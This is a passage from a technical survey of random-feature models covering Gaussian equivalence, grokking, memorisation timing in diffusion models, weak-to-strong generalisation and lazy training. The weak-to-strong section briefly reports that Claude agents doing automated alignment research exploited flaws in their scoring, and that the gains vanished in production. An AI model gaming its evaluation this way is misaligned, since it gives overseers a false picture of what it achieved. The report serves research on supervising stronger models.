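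Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz proved the equivalence for ridge regression, with error measured by squared loss, when the numbers of samples and features grow like other powers of d. They warned that the equivalence would not generally hold for other losses.

### Two targets with the same Gaussian model

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, by Wen, Hu and colleagues, examines this failure when N and n are of order d². The experiment used ReLU features, Gaussian inputs in 50 dimensions, n/d² = 0.5 (1,250 examples) and a ridge penalty of 0.001. It compared two targets:

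- A random polynomial, 1 + 2Q(x) + C(x), where Q is a random quadratic, C is a random cubic, and each has variance 1.
- A function of a single direction u, 1 + 2H₂(u·x) + H₃(u·x).

Both have variance 4 in the quadratic part and 1 in the cubic part. The Gaussian model therefore predicts the same errors for both.

Wen and colleagues trained models with either squared loss or the hinge loss used in classification. They tested them with either squared loss or the 0–1 loss, which counts misclassifications. The table shows whether the Gaussian prediction was correct.

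| Training loss | Test loss | Random polynomial | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | yes | yes |
| Squared | 0–1 | yes | no |
| Hinge | Squared | yes | no |
| Hinge | 0–1 | yes | no |

For the single-direction target, equivalence fails as soon as either loss is not quadratic.

### Where the non-Gaussian term comes from

A simpler model shows the cause. Suppose the features are the 1,275 quadratic terms themselves. Any weighted sum of them has the form (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2 for some symmetric matrix B. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of B, this becomes

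Σ bᵢH₂(gᵢ),

where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues of B and the gᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

For a random quadratic, many eigenvalues contribute and none dominates, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. For the target H₂(u·x), the matrix B is uuᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the sum is a single squared Gaussian, shifted and rescaled. If the sum has variance 1, its fourth moment is 3 + 12Σbᵢ⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. In 50 dimensions, this is about 3.5 for a random quadratic and 15 for H₂(u·x).

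Ridge regression passes this shape on to the predictions. Wen and colleagues show that the fitted function is a multiple α of the target plus an error whose matrix has only small eigenvalues. For the single-direction target, the prediction on a new input therefore behaves like

αH₂(g) + s·g′,

where g = u·x, g′ is an independent standard Gaussian number and s is the size of the error. The Gaussian model puts a Gaussian number in place of H₂(g), in both the target and the prediction. This leaves their means, variances and covariance unchanged, and the expected squared error depends on nothing else.

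Other losses depend on the full distribution. H₂(g) is positive only when |g| exceeds 1, which happens 32% of the time, whereas a centred Gaussian variable is positive half the time. If the task is to predict the sign of the target and α = s = 1, the Gaussian model gives an error rate of 25%, but the true rate is about 29%.

The equivalence holds for the same label when N and n are of order d, so the non-Gaussian label alone does not cause the failure. In that regime, one can treat the label as a nonlinear function of the Gaussian variable u·x. The features carry no usable information about H₂(u·x), so the model's output stays Gaussian. When N and n are of order d², the model learns part of H₂(u·x), and its output no longer satisfies the condition in Montanari and Saeed's proof.

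Yaakoubi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear models with non-Gaussian inputs. If the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian, the output on a new input is the average weight vector's prediction plus independent Gaussian noise, so the output is Gaussian only if that average prediction is. In an example with 50 training points and 30 two-peaked input variables, a Gaussian substitute predicted the test error correctly for squared loss, even though the output was not Gaussian. The prediction failed when they mixed some absolute error into the training loss. Much of their theory depends on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data.

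### Adding the missing components

The repair is to leave the part of the features that depends on u·x unchanged and replace only the rest with Gaussian numbers. The feature with first-layer vector w becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(w·u)(u·x) + μ₂(w·u)²H₂(u·x) + Gaussian remainder.

The remainder is independent of u·x, and its covariances between features match those of the parts it replaces. Of the 1,275 quadratic terms in 50 dimensions, only H₂(u·x) needs to stay non-Gaussian. If the label depends on s directions, s(s + 1)/2 terms must stay non-Gaussian, which is six terms for three directions. A single term can matter among so many because the fitted model gives it a large weight.

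Products of u·x with the other coordinates also depend on u·x, but one can still replace them because they remain uncorrelated for a given value of u·x and the model spreads its weight over many of them.

Wen and colleagues call this the conditional Gaussian equivalent model and prove that it gives the correct limiting training and test errors for a broad class of smooth convex losses. Its predictions matched the experiment for all four combinations of losses. The experiment goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which assumes a polynomial activation with a linear component that shrinks slowly as d grows. The theorem also requires a ridge penalty, which can shrink like a small power of 1/d, but the proof doesn't cover exact interpolation. The test-error result also requires a training loss with enough curvature, such as a slightly modified logistic loss.

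If the label has no linear directions of this kind, as with the random polynomial, the conditional model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one. When the numbers of samples and features are of order d³ or higher, the conditional model must also condition on some higher-degree parts of the target.

### Ridge regression and classification

The failure doesn't affect the main results on ridge regression, because they use squared error for both training and testing. For squared loss, the Gaussian prediction was correct even with a single-direction target, which lacks the random coefficients that Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz assume. This supports one of their conjectures. The Gaussian formula can still fail for squared error with other kinds of input, as in the sparse-feature model of the previous section, where it gave the wrong data exponent.

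Even when ridge regression fits a classifier's weights, the formula may predict the squared error correctly but give the wrong share of misclassified examples, as in the second row of the table of losses. This matters for image experiments that fit class labels by least squares and then report classification accuracy.

The failure also affects the interpolation threshold in classification, where an exact fit requires only the correct sign on every training example. With random labels, the threshold is about N = n/2 instead of N = n, but it moves when the labels depend on a single direction. In simulations with 1,125 examples in 50 dimensions, the ordinary Gaussian model predicted the wrong threshold, while the conditional model's prediction was close to the measured value. The conditional model also accurately predicted double descent in logistic regression with a very small penalty.

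## Random-feature networks stopped early or trained for very long

As in linear regression, gradient descent on fixed features first fits the patterns in the training labels that have large eigenvalues in the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ. After training time t, a fraction e^(−ts) of a pattern with eigenvalue s remains unfitted. Stopping early helps if the directions with small eigenvalues contain mostly noise. If they contain signal, or remnants of a random initialization, the model may predict well only long after it has fitted the training data.

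### Two patterns with different fitting times

Suppose a model has two features and two training examples. The feature vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the labels are 1.1 and 0.9. The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0.02. The large one belongs to the average of the two labels and the small one to the difference between them. Starting from zero, the weights at time t are

a₁ = 1 − e^(−2t) and a₂ = 1 − e^(−0.02t).

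The first weight gets halfway to its final value at t = 0.35, and the second at t = 35.

The table gives the average test error on two new inputs, with features (1, 1) and (1, −1), for two possible targets. One target is always 1, and the difference between the training labels is noise. The other target has true weights (1, 1), and the training labels are exact.

| t | a₁ | a₂ | Training error | Test error if the difference is noise | Test error if the difference is signal |
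|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.0096 | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.0067 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.0014 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.000003 | 0.96 | 0.0003 |

By t = 2 the training error has fallen by 99%. If the difference is noise, this is about the best time to stop, and the final model is no better than predicting zero. If the difference is signal, the model has hardly begun to learn the second weight, and most of the improvement comes much later. The training error is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

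Noise in slow directions is especially harmful near the interpolation threshold. In the Gaussian linear model with d/n = 1.1, the weakest pattern takes about 1,800 times as long to fit as the strongest. *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model* (2020) finds that gradient descent on a random-feature model therefore takes a long time to reach the large test error of the minimum-norm interpolator. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) finds that the minimum-norm fit to 500 MNIST images has the usual error peak at N = 500, but a training run of ordinary length may stop well before reaching that error. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021) gives formulas for the random-feature model's training and test errors at every training time in the high-dimensional limit.

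### Delayed generalisation in ridge regression

In grokking, a model's test error falls only long after the model has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022 for networks learning modular addition, and many later explanations attribute it to feature learning. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran prove that grokking also occurs with fixed features.

Their model has more features than examples, and the labels are noiseless. Some weight vector a\* gives the correct answer for every input. Gradient descent minimises

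(1/2n)‖y − Φa‖² + (λ/2)‖a‖²,

starting from independent Gaussian weights with variance σ₀². The penalty is also known as weight decay, because at each step it shrinks all the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ.

Weight decay multiplies the null-space part of the starting weights, which would otherwise never change, by (1 − ηλ)^k over k steps. The part that affects the training predictions converges faster, with its error shrinking by a factor of at most 1 − ηs_min/n − ηλ per step, where s_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. If λ is far below s_min/n, the model fits the training labels long before weight decay removes the null-space part. Weights that start at zero have no null-space part, so this delay does not occur.

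Let k₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and k₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c, with c ≥ ε. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

k₁ ≤ n·ln(6b²‖a₀‖²/ε) / (2ηs_min) and

k₂ ≥ ln[(N − n)σ₀² / (2(√(c/v_min) + ‖a\*‖)²)] / (4ηλ).

Here a₀ is the starting weight vector, b is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and v_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. Only the second bound contains λ, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. The theorem also guarantees that the test error eventually falls below ε if n is large enough and λ is small enough.

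One experiment used 100 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features of variance 1/1,000, with η = 1, σ₀² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and both error thresholds at 0.01. A sharper version of the bounds for Gaussian features puts k₁ below about 1,500 steps and k₂ above about 12,000. Direct calculation gives a few hundred steps for k₁ and about 23,000 for k₂.

Meeting the test threshold of 0.01 is weak evidence of generalisation in this experiment. The true weight vector has length 1, so the target's power is only 0.001, and a model that always predicted zero would already meet the threshold. The long delay is the time needed to remove the random initialisation rather than to learn the target.

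Xu and colleagues also trained the output weights of a random ReLU network with 10,000 features on 100 examples in 100 dimensions, with λ = 0.00001. The target was a single ReLU neuron. The theorem does not cover this case because the random features can only approximate the target, but the test error again fell long after the training error. The table compares the two experiments.

| Change | Gaussian features | Random ReLU features |
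|---|---|---|
| Less weight decay | k₂ grows like 1/λ | Test error falls later |
| Fewer examples | Training error falls sooner | Training error falls sooner |
| More features | Little effect on k₁ or k₂ | Delay not much longer |
| Larger initial scale | k₁ and k₂ both grow logarithmically | Delay not much longer, but a wider gap between test and training error before the late improvement |

In the last row, the scale refers to the starting output weights for Gaussian features, but to the frozen first layer for the ReLU network. Changing the first layer's scale also rescales the features.

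A hundred examples are also too few to learn the ReLU neuron well. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, Mei and Montanari's formulas imply that even the minimum-norm fit of a very wide model would have an error of about 60% of the target's variance. The model again improves late in training because the effect of its random initialization fades.

The frozen model therefore shows that a long delay can occur without feature learning or a deep network, but delays in trained networks may have a different cause. When Xu and colleagues trained both layers, the same settings had similar effects, but the target in that experiment was the zero function, which requires no useful features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) both with fixed features and with feature learning, so measuring this relationship cannot distinguish between them.

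*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) questions whether grokking requires weight decay and describes a model in which the delay can persist without it. The two-pattern example with signal in the slow direction also has a delay without weight decay. For noisy labels, Xu and colleagues observed grokking in experiments but did not prove that it occurs. They warn that when the features cannot represent the target exactly, a very small penalty may prevent good generalisation altogether.

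### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. To train one, engineers add Gaussian noise to the training images and fit a network to predict the noise from the noisy image. This is a regression problem whose ideal solution gives the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy images increases fastest. Generation starts from pure noise and uses the estimated score to move step by step towards a clean image.

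With a finite training set, the function that exactly minimises the training error is the score of the noisy training images alone. Unless n is exponentially large in d, generating with this function produces copies of the training images instead of new ones, so an exact fit is harmful here, though it can be harmless in ordinary regression.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long diffusion models train before they start copying their training images. They trained U-Nets, a standard convolutional design for diffusion models, on 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They judged image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

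For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. The network began to copy training images after about 300n steps. When n is more than a few hundred, there is therefore a period in which the network produces good, original images, and this period grows linearly with n. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% were at 1.62 million.

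Copying still began at a time proportional to n when Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every step, for datasets of 128 to 512 faces. They thereby ruled out the explanation that copying starts later on larger datasets because, with a fixed batch size, each image appears less often. The times to reach both stages were inversely proportional to the width of the U-Net's layers. In a smaller test on synthetic data, the Adam optimiser shortened both times but did not change the linear dependence on n.

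### The random-feature account

To explain the gap, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a random-feature network that estimates the score of Gaussian data. The network has one set of output weights for each of the d coordinates, and all the weights start at zero. The relevant matrix contains the average product of every pair of features, taken over the training examples and the added noise. When N is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the matrix's eigenvalues form three groups.

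| Number of eigenvalues | Typical size | Effect of fitting these directions |
|---|---|---|
| About d | N/d | Training and test error both fall |
| About n | N/n | Training error falls, test error rises |
| The rest | A small constant | None on either error |

The fitting time is proportional to N/d divided by the eigenvalue, so it is of order 1 for the first group and of order n/d for the second. Roughly, a direction in the first group reflects what the examples have in common, so all n terms of the average training error contribute to its gradient. A direction in the second group is largely specific to one example, which has a weight of only 1/n in the average.

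Simulations with d = 100 and N = 6,400 showed the same two phases. The next table compares the U-Net results with the theory.

| | U-Nets on faces | Random-feature network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn a good score | About 100,000 steps for every n | Independent of n |
| Start of overfitting | Proportional to n | Proportional to n when N is far above n |
| Start of copying | About 300n steps, some time after overfitting begins | Not calculated |
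| Gap between test and training error after long training | Shrinks as n grows | Shrinks as n grows |

The frozen model thus reproduces both time scales even though its features never change. It does not predict how many training steps a U-Net takes, and its second phase is marked by rising test error rather than by copies of training examples.

### Overfitting without copying

Other experiments support the linear dependence on n. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found it independently in image models, including a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a small dataset. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Their images began to diverge only when memorisation began, so until then the models had learned largely the same thing. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) argues that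 the linear delay in memorisation largely explains why practical models rarely copy their training data, and that researchers should now ask what a model learns before copying begins.

Fixed features give a limited answer to that question. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse a kernel model with n of order d and find three phases:

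1. At training times of order d, the model learns an approximation to the covariance of the data, and its test error reaches a minimum.
2. At times that are longer by some power of d, the training error vanishes. On typical new inputs, the model now treats the data as pure noise.
3. Only at times longer than any power of d does the model copy its training examples.

The training error can therefore fall to zero without any copying. This cannot happen in Bonnaire and colleagues' random-feature network, which is not rich enough to bring the training error to zero. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, during the first phase and the start of the second, the samples are approximately Gaussian whatever the data look like. At this sample size, a model with such fixed features can explain when overfitting begins, but not how a U-Net produces a convincing new face.

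A follow-up by Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), traces the slow directions to diffusion training reusing each image with many draws of noise. With only one draw per image, the problem is ordinary regression with noisy labels, and the group of slow directions does not exist. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same connection by solving the random-feature model for any number of draws. Overfitting can be benign with one draw but becomes harmful with many.

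Urfin and colleagues then tested whether the slow directions cause copying in a network that does learn features. They trained a U-Net on 256 faces with eight noise draws each and tracked its tangent kernel. The eigenvalues stayed in two groups throughout training, separated by a gap near the n-th eigenvalue, while the share of copies rose from zero to 86%. A ridge penalty equal to the n-th eigenvalue, which mainly suppresses the slow group, kept the share of copies at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and did not increase the test error. The theory predicts about d eigenvalues in the fast group, but the face images gave about n.

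A single copying time also does not show differences between images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that models copy common kinds of example before rare ones, and parts of examples before whole ones. Counting copies can also miss memorisation. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a model trained on 2,000 CIFAR10 images no longer generated detectable copies, but its training images were still attractors, meaning that the denoising process returned to them when it started close enough.

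## A random-feature student that outperforms its random-feature teacher

A model trained only on a weaker model's outputs can predict better than the weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI named this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, after observing it in language models. It also occurs between two random-feature models that differ only in width. The wider student can outperform its narrower teacher if early stopping or a ridge penalty keeps it from copying the teacher exactly.

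### The effect in language models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using small language models to supervise large ones as a stand-in. They fine-tuned a small teacher model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger student model on those labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, which is 0% if it only matches its teacher and 100% if it does as well as the same large model trained on correct labels.

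With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

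The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had been trained on every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked raised recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required correct labels.

EleutherAI later found the effect on all 21 language datasets it tried with smaller open models, but most attempts to strengthen it failed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported 97% recovery on a chat dataset with methods that Claude agents developed over five days. Two human researchers had reached 23% in seven days. The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results vanished in production* reports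 that the gains did not carry over to production. The effect is therefore well established, but no method reliably produces a large gain.

### How the student removes errors

In the random-feature version, a teacher with N features learns from true labels, and a much wider student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher has unlimited noiseless data, so its width is its only limitation.

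To reproduce a strong pattern of the kernel, the teacher adds up features that contain it. Those features also contain weak patterns, and N weights are too few to cancel them all, so the best compromise contains too little of the target and small amounts of many unrelated patterns.

The teacher's test error E determines the sizes of these two errors. Let the target have power 1. The teacher's prediction is the projection of the target onto the span of its features, so it contains a share 1 − E of the target and misses a share E. The missing share contributes E² to the test error, and the unrelated patterns contribute the remaining E(1 − E). If E is 0.1, these contributions are 0.01 and 0.09.

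A very wide student can fit each pattern separately, and as in the previous section, it fits those with large eigenvalues first. When it has fitted these strong patterns, it has barely begun to fit the weak ones, which contain most of the teacher's unrelated errors. Stopping training at this point leaves those errors out, and a ridge penalty has a similar effect. Without early stopping or a penalty, the student eventually reproduces the teacher's function exactly and has the same test error.

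The student can't recover the missing share of the target, because it starts from zero and moves towards the teacher's outputs, and nothing in those outputs shows that they are too small.

### A worked example

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, by Oliveira and Paquette (October 2026), gives a formula for the student's error at any stopping time. In the notation of the eigenvalue formula, the teacher learns a share Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) of pattern i, where γ solves ΣLᵢ = N. Its error is E = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ². An infinitely wide student that fits a share gᵢ of pattern i in the teacher's outputs has the error

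Σ(1 − gᵢLᵢ)²vᵢ² + [ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ²] · [ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)gᵢ² / ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)].

The first sum is the part of the target that the student misses, and the rest is the unrelated error that it copies. With early stopping, gᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢt). If every gᵢ is 1, the expression reduces to E.

Suppose the kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and the target is one of the strong patterns. For a teacher with 100 features, γ is 0.109 and E is 0.098. About 99% of the teacher's unrelated error lies in the weak patterns.

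| Training time t | Missed target | Copied error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0485 | 0.0006 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0009 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0096 | 0.0017 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0359 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.0096 | 0.0886 | 0.098 |

At t = 10 the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. A student of this width trained on true labels would reach zero error, so this student has recovered 89% of the gap between the teacher and that student, measured in squared error. The choice of t need not be precise here, because the error stays below 0.014 from t = 5 to t = 200. With a ridge penalty instead, gᵢ is λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ) for some δ, and the best δ gives an error of 0.013.

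The teacher's labels alone aren't enough to determine when to stop, because the student's disagreement with the teacher shrinks throughout training, even after t = 100, when the student's true error is rising.

This disagreement can still help bound the student's error. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) call its mean square the misfit and show that, under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. At t = 10 the misfit is 0.086, which would limit the student's error to 0.012. But their result assumes that the student fits the teacher's labels as well as it can. A large misfit alone doesn't imply a small error, since an untrained student has a misfit of 0.90 and has learned nothing.

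### How large the gain can be

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, were the first to analyse this teacher and student. They assume a teacher trained on unlimited true data and an infinitely wide student that starts from zero and stops early. If the teacher's error is E, the student's error can be as low as about E^1.49 for ReLU features and can reach the order of E² for networks with a linear activation. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 could then lead to a student error of 0.001 with ReLU features and 0.0001 with a linear activation. The exponent 1.49 relies on Gaussian equivalence, but the more general bound behind it does not.

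They also prove that the student's error is at least

¼(√(1 + 3E) − √(1 − E))²,

which is close to E² for small E and never below ¾E². The proof uses the fact that the student keeps between none and all of each pattern in the teacher's prediction. Its own prediction must therefore lie inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher's prediction. The bound is the squared distance from the target to this ball.

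In the worked example the bound is 0.0089, so the student is close to the best possible error. A poor teacher limits the student much more. If the teacher's error E is 0.9, compared with 1 for predicting zero, the student's error is at least 0.65, and it can recover at most 28% of the gap. The bound holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for many training methods. So even a good student trained this way can't become accurate if its teacher is only slightly better than chance.

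### When the gain is quadratic

Oliveira and Paquette find that ReLU students can reach an error of order E², instead of E^1.49, when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and the target consists of patterns of a single degree. The teacher must be wide enough to learn that degree, which for a quadratic target requires a width that grows faster than d². The ReLU bound of Medvedev and colleagues guarantees an improvement only for widths above d⁴.

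The stopping time determines how much of this gain the student gets. The table gives the growth rates for a quadratic target and a teacher with d⁵ features, whose error is of order d⁻³. Logarithmic factors are left out.

| Highest degree the student has fitted | Student's error | In terms of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No useful learning |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ | E² |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ | E^(5/3) |
| 6 | d⁻³ | E |

A student that stops after degree 4 has already copied some of the teacher's errors. One that continues to degree 6 also reaches the patterns just too weak for the teacher to learn, which contain most of the teacher's errors.

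When a target has parts of several degrees, the best stopping time can be a compromise. Suppose the quadratic target also has a small part of degree 4, with power of order d⁻⁵. A student that stops after degree 2 misses this part, and one that continues to degree 4 copies teacher errors of the same order. The student's best error is therefore of order d⁻⁵ instead of d⁻⁶.

The gain can also disappear almost entirely. With d³ features, the teacher cannot learn the degree-4 part of the target. If that part has power of order 1/d, it leaves an error of order 1/d in both models, and the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. A large gain requires the teacher both to have a low error and to have learned every part of the target that matters.

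These results concern the formula, which Oliveira and Paquette assume describes real ReLU networks. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions agree closely with it. Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the networks themselves, and their result also covers a fixed input dimension with a growing teacher.

### When the student learns at a faster rate

In practice, the teacher has limited, noisy data, and the student has limited width and a limited number of teacher labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (March 2026), covers this case for ridge regression. It examines when the student's error falls faster than the teacher's as the number of true labels, n, grows. The kernel eigenvalues and target follow the power laws used earlier, λᵢ = i^(−α) and vᵢ² = i^(−1−2αr).

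If the teacher has the best width and penalty, no student can have a faster rate. Otherwise, a student can have a faster rate only if it fits fewer patterns than the teacher does. It can then improve on the teacher in two ways.

One way the student can outperform its teacher is by removing noise. When α = 2, r = 1/2 and the noise variance is 1, a very wide teacher that fits n noisy labels with no penalty has about 1 added to its error by the noise, however large n becomes. This added error is spread over roughly n patterns, while the target lies mostly in the first few. A student with a suitable penalty and at least about n teacher labels can keep only the first n^(1/3) patterns, and its error then falls like n^(−2/3), the best rate any method could achieve from the true labels.

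The other way is to correct a teacher that is too narrow, which works even with noiseless labels. This requires a smooth target (r above 1/2) and a student wider than its teacher. With α = 2 and r = 1, a teacher with n^0.3 features and no penalty has an error of order n^(−0.6). A well-tuned student with n^0.6 features and n^0.4 teacher labels can reach n^(−0.8), again the best possible rate. With a million true labels, the teacher would have about 63 features, and the student would have about 4,000 features and 250 teacher labels.

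More teacher labels do not always help. If their number grows without limit and the penalty does not grow fast enough, the penalty stops mattering and only a small width keeps the student from copying the teacher. The student must then be narrower than the teacher to learn at a faster rate, so the "strong" model is the smaller one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also cites language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

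The rates come from a formula for the test error that Wu, Chen and colleagues prove accurate up to an additive term. When the student is very good, that term can exceed the student's test error, so the proof covers only cases where the test error falls slowly. These cases include some where the teacher's error does not fall at all, but not the two numerical cases above. The formula agreed well with simulations, including some on MNIST.

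### Differences from the language-model experiments

The largest difference is pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has good internal representations of the task, so weak labels need only bring these out. The random-feature student starts from zero, with nothing learned for the labels to bring out. Better features do not remove the limit on improvement, but a pretrained starting point can, because fine-tuning may begin from a function that is already close to the target, as Medvedev and colleagues explain.

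Pretraining may also explain successes that the random-feature model cannot reproduce. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 answered correctly even on hard problems where its small teacher failed. In the random-feature model, both networks have the same average kernel, and the student can only shrink what is already in the teacher's outputs, so it also misses any part of the target that the teacher missed.

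The teacher's mistakes are also unusually easy to remove in this model, because they come from a random first layer and lie mostly in weak patterns, which the student fits last. Human supervisors can make systematic mistakes, and a student may learn these as quickly as the task itself, in which case early stopping would not remove them. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern about their own experiments: future models may have learned a great deal about human behaviour, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than those of a small language model.

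## Wide networks whose weights barely move in training

A network can behave like a random-feature model even when all its layers are trained, provided its weights stay close to their starting values. Its features are then the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training, which are random because the starting weights are. This is called lazy training. Some common ways of scaling the weights lead to lazy training as width grows, but the networks that do best on images don't train this way.

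### Gradients as random features

Write p for the list of all the weights in a network and p₀ for their starting values. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately

f(x; p) ≈ f(x; p₀) + g(x)·(p − p₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at p₀. Since g(x) stays fixed during training, fitting this approximation is linear regression on the features g(x), and the coefficients are the changes in the weights.

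In the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), the gradient with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x)/√N, the ordinary random feature. The gradient with respect to wᵢ is aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x/√N, which adds d more features per neuron, where d is the input dimension. With 1,000 neurons and 784 pixels, these gradients give 785,000 features, called tangent features, but they depend on only 1,000 independently drawn neurons.

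As N grows, the inner product of g(x) and g(x′) approaches

E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)] + E[a²]·(x·x′)·E[σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x′)].

The first term is the kernel for training the last layer alone, and the second comes from training the first layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the sum in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that in fully connected networks of any depth, the tangent kernel approaches a fixed function as the layers widen, and that in that limit it stays constant during training.

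For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights, the second term, which comes from the first layer, is (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the inputs. For inputs of length one, both terms equal 0.5 when the inputs are identical. At an angle of 10 degrees, the last-layer term is 1.5% lower and the first-layer term is 7% lower, so the tangent kernel separates nearby inputs more sharply than the last-layer term alone.

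On the high-dimensional sphere, with n proportional to d, this sharper peak acts as a larger built-in ridge. The earlier calculation gives a ridge of 0.68d for the tangent kernel, compared with 0.36d for the last-layer kernel. With n = 3d and a linear target of power 1, this raises the noiseless error of an infinitely wide network from 0.028 to 0.068. With noise variance 1, the error falls from 0.35 to 0.31. Lazy training of the first layer therefore changes only the ridge in this setting, and the model still learns only the linear part of the target.

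### Why each weight moves less as width grows

With a general scale α in place of the factor 1/√N, the network is f(x) = α Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). Moving every weight by δ in a helpful direction changes the output by about αNδ. If training has to change the output by about 1, then δ is about 1/(αN). The linear approximation ignores second-order changes, which add up to about αNδ², or 1/(αN).

With α = 1/√N, both quantities shrink like 1/√N, so the linear approximation becomes exact as N grows. With α = 1/N, both stay of order 1 at any width, and the first layer keeps learning.

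Training can be solved exactly for N ReLU neurons and one training input, x = 1, with label 1. Every first-layer weight starts at 1. Half the output weights start at 1 and half at −1, so the initial output is zero. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies both weights of each neuron in the first half by e^s and those in the second half by e^(−s). The output is then αN·sinh(2s), which equals the label when sinh(2s) = 1/(αN).

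| Width | Change in each weight, α = 1/√N | Change in each weight, α = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5.1% or −4.9% | +55% or −36% |
| 10,000 | +0.5% or −0.5% | +55% or −36% |

The linear approximation predicts changes of 5%, 0.5% and 50% in either direction, so it is accurate only for α = 1/√N.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that the cause is the scale of the output rather than the width itself. For squared loss, training is lazy if

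(distance from initial outputs to labels) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much less than 1, where slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a large factor multiplies the slope and the curvature by the same factor, so the ratio falls, provided the initial output is zero or stays bounded. Even a narrow network can therefore be lazy. Larger starting weights have the same effect: in a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all of them quadruples the output.

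They tested this with labels generated by three ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions. They trained a network of 50 neurons on 1,000 examples. Its error rose as they increased the size of its starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linearised model. When they varied the width N instead, wide networks predicted poorly with the scale 1/√N, but their error stayed close to zero with the scale 1/N.

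### Which parameterisations keep feature learning

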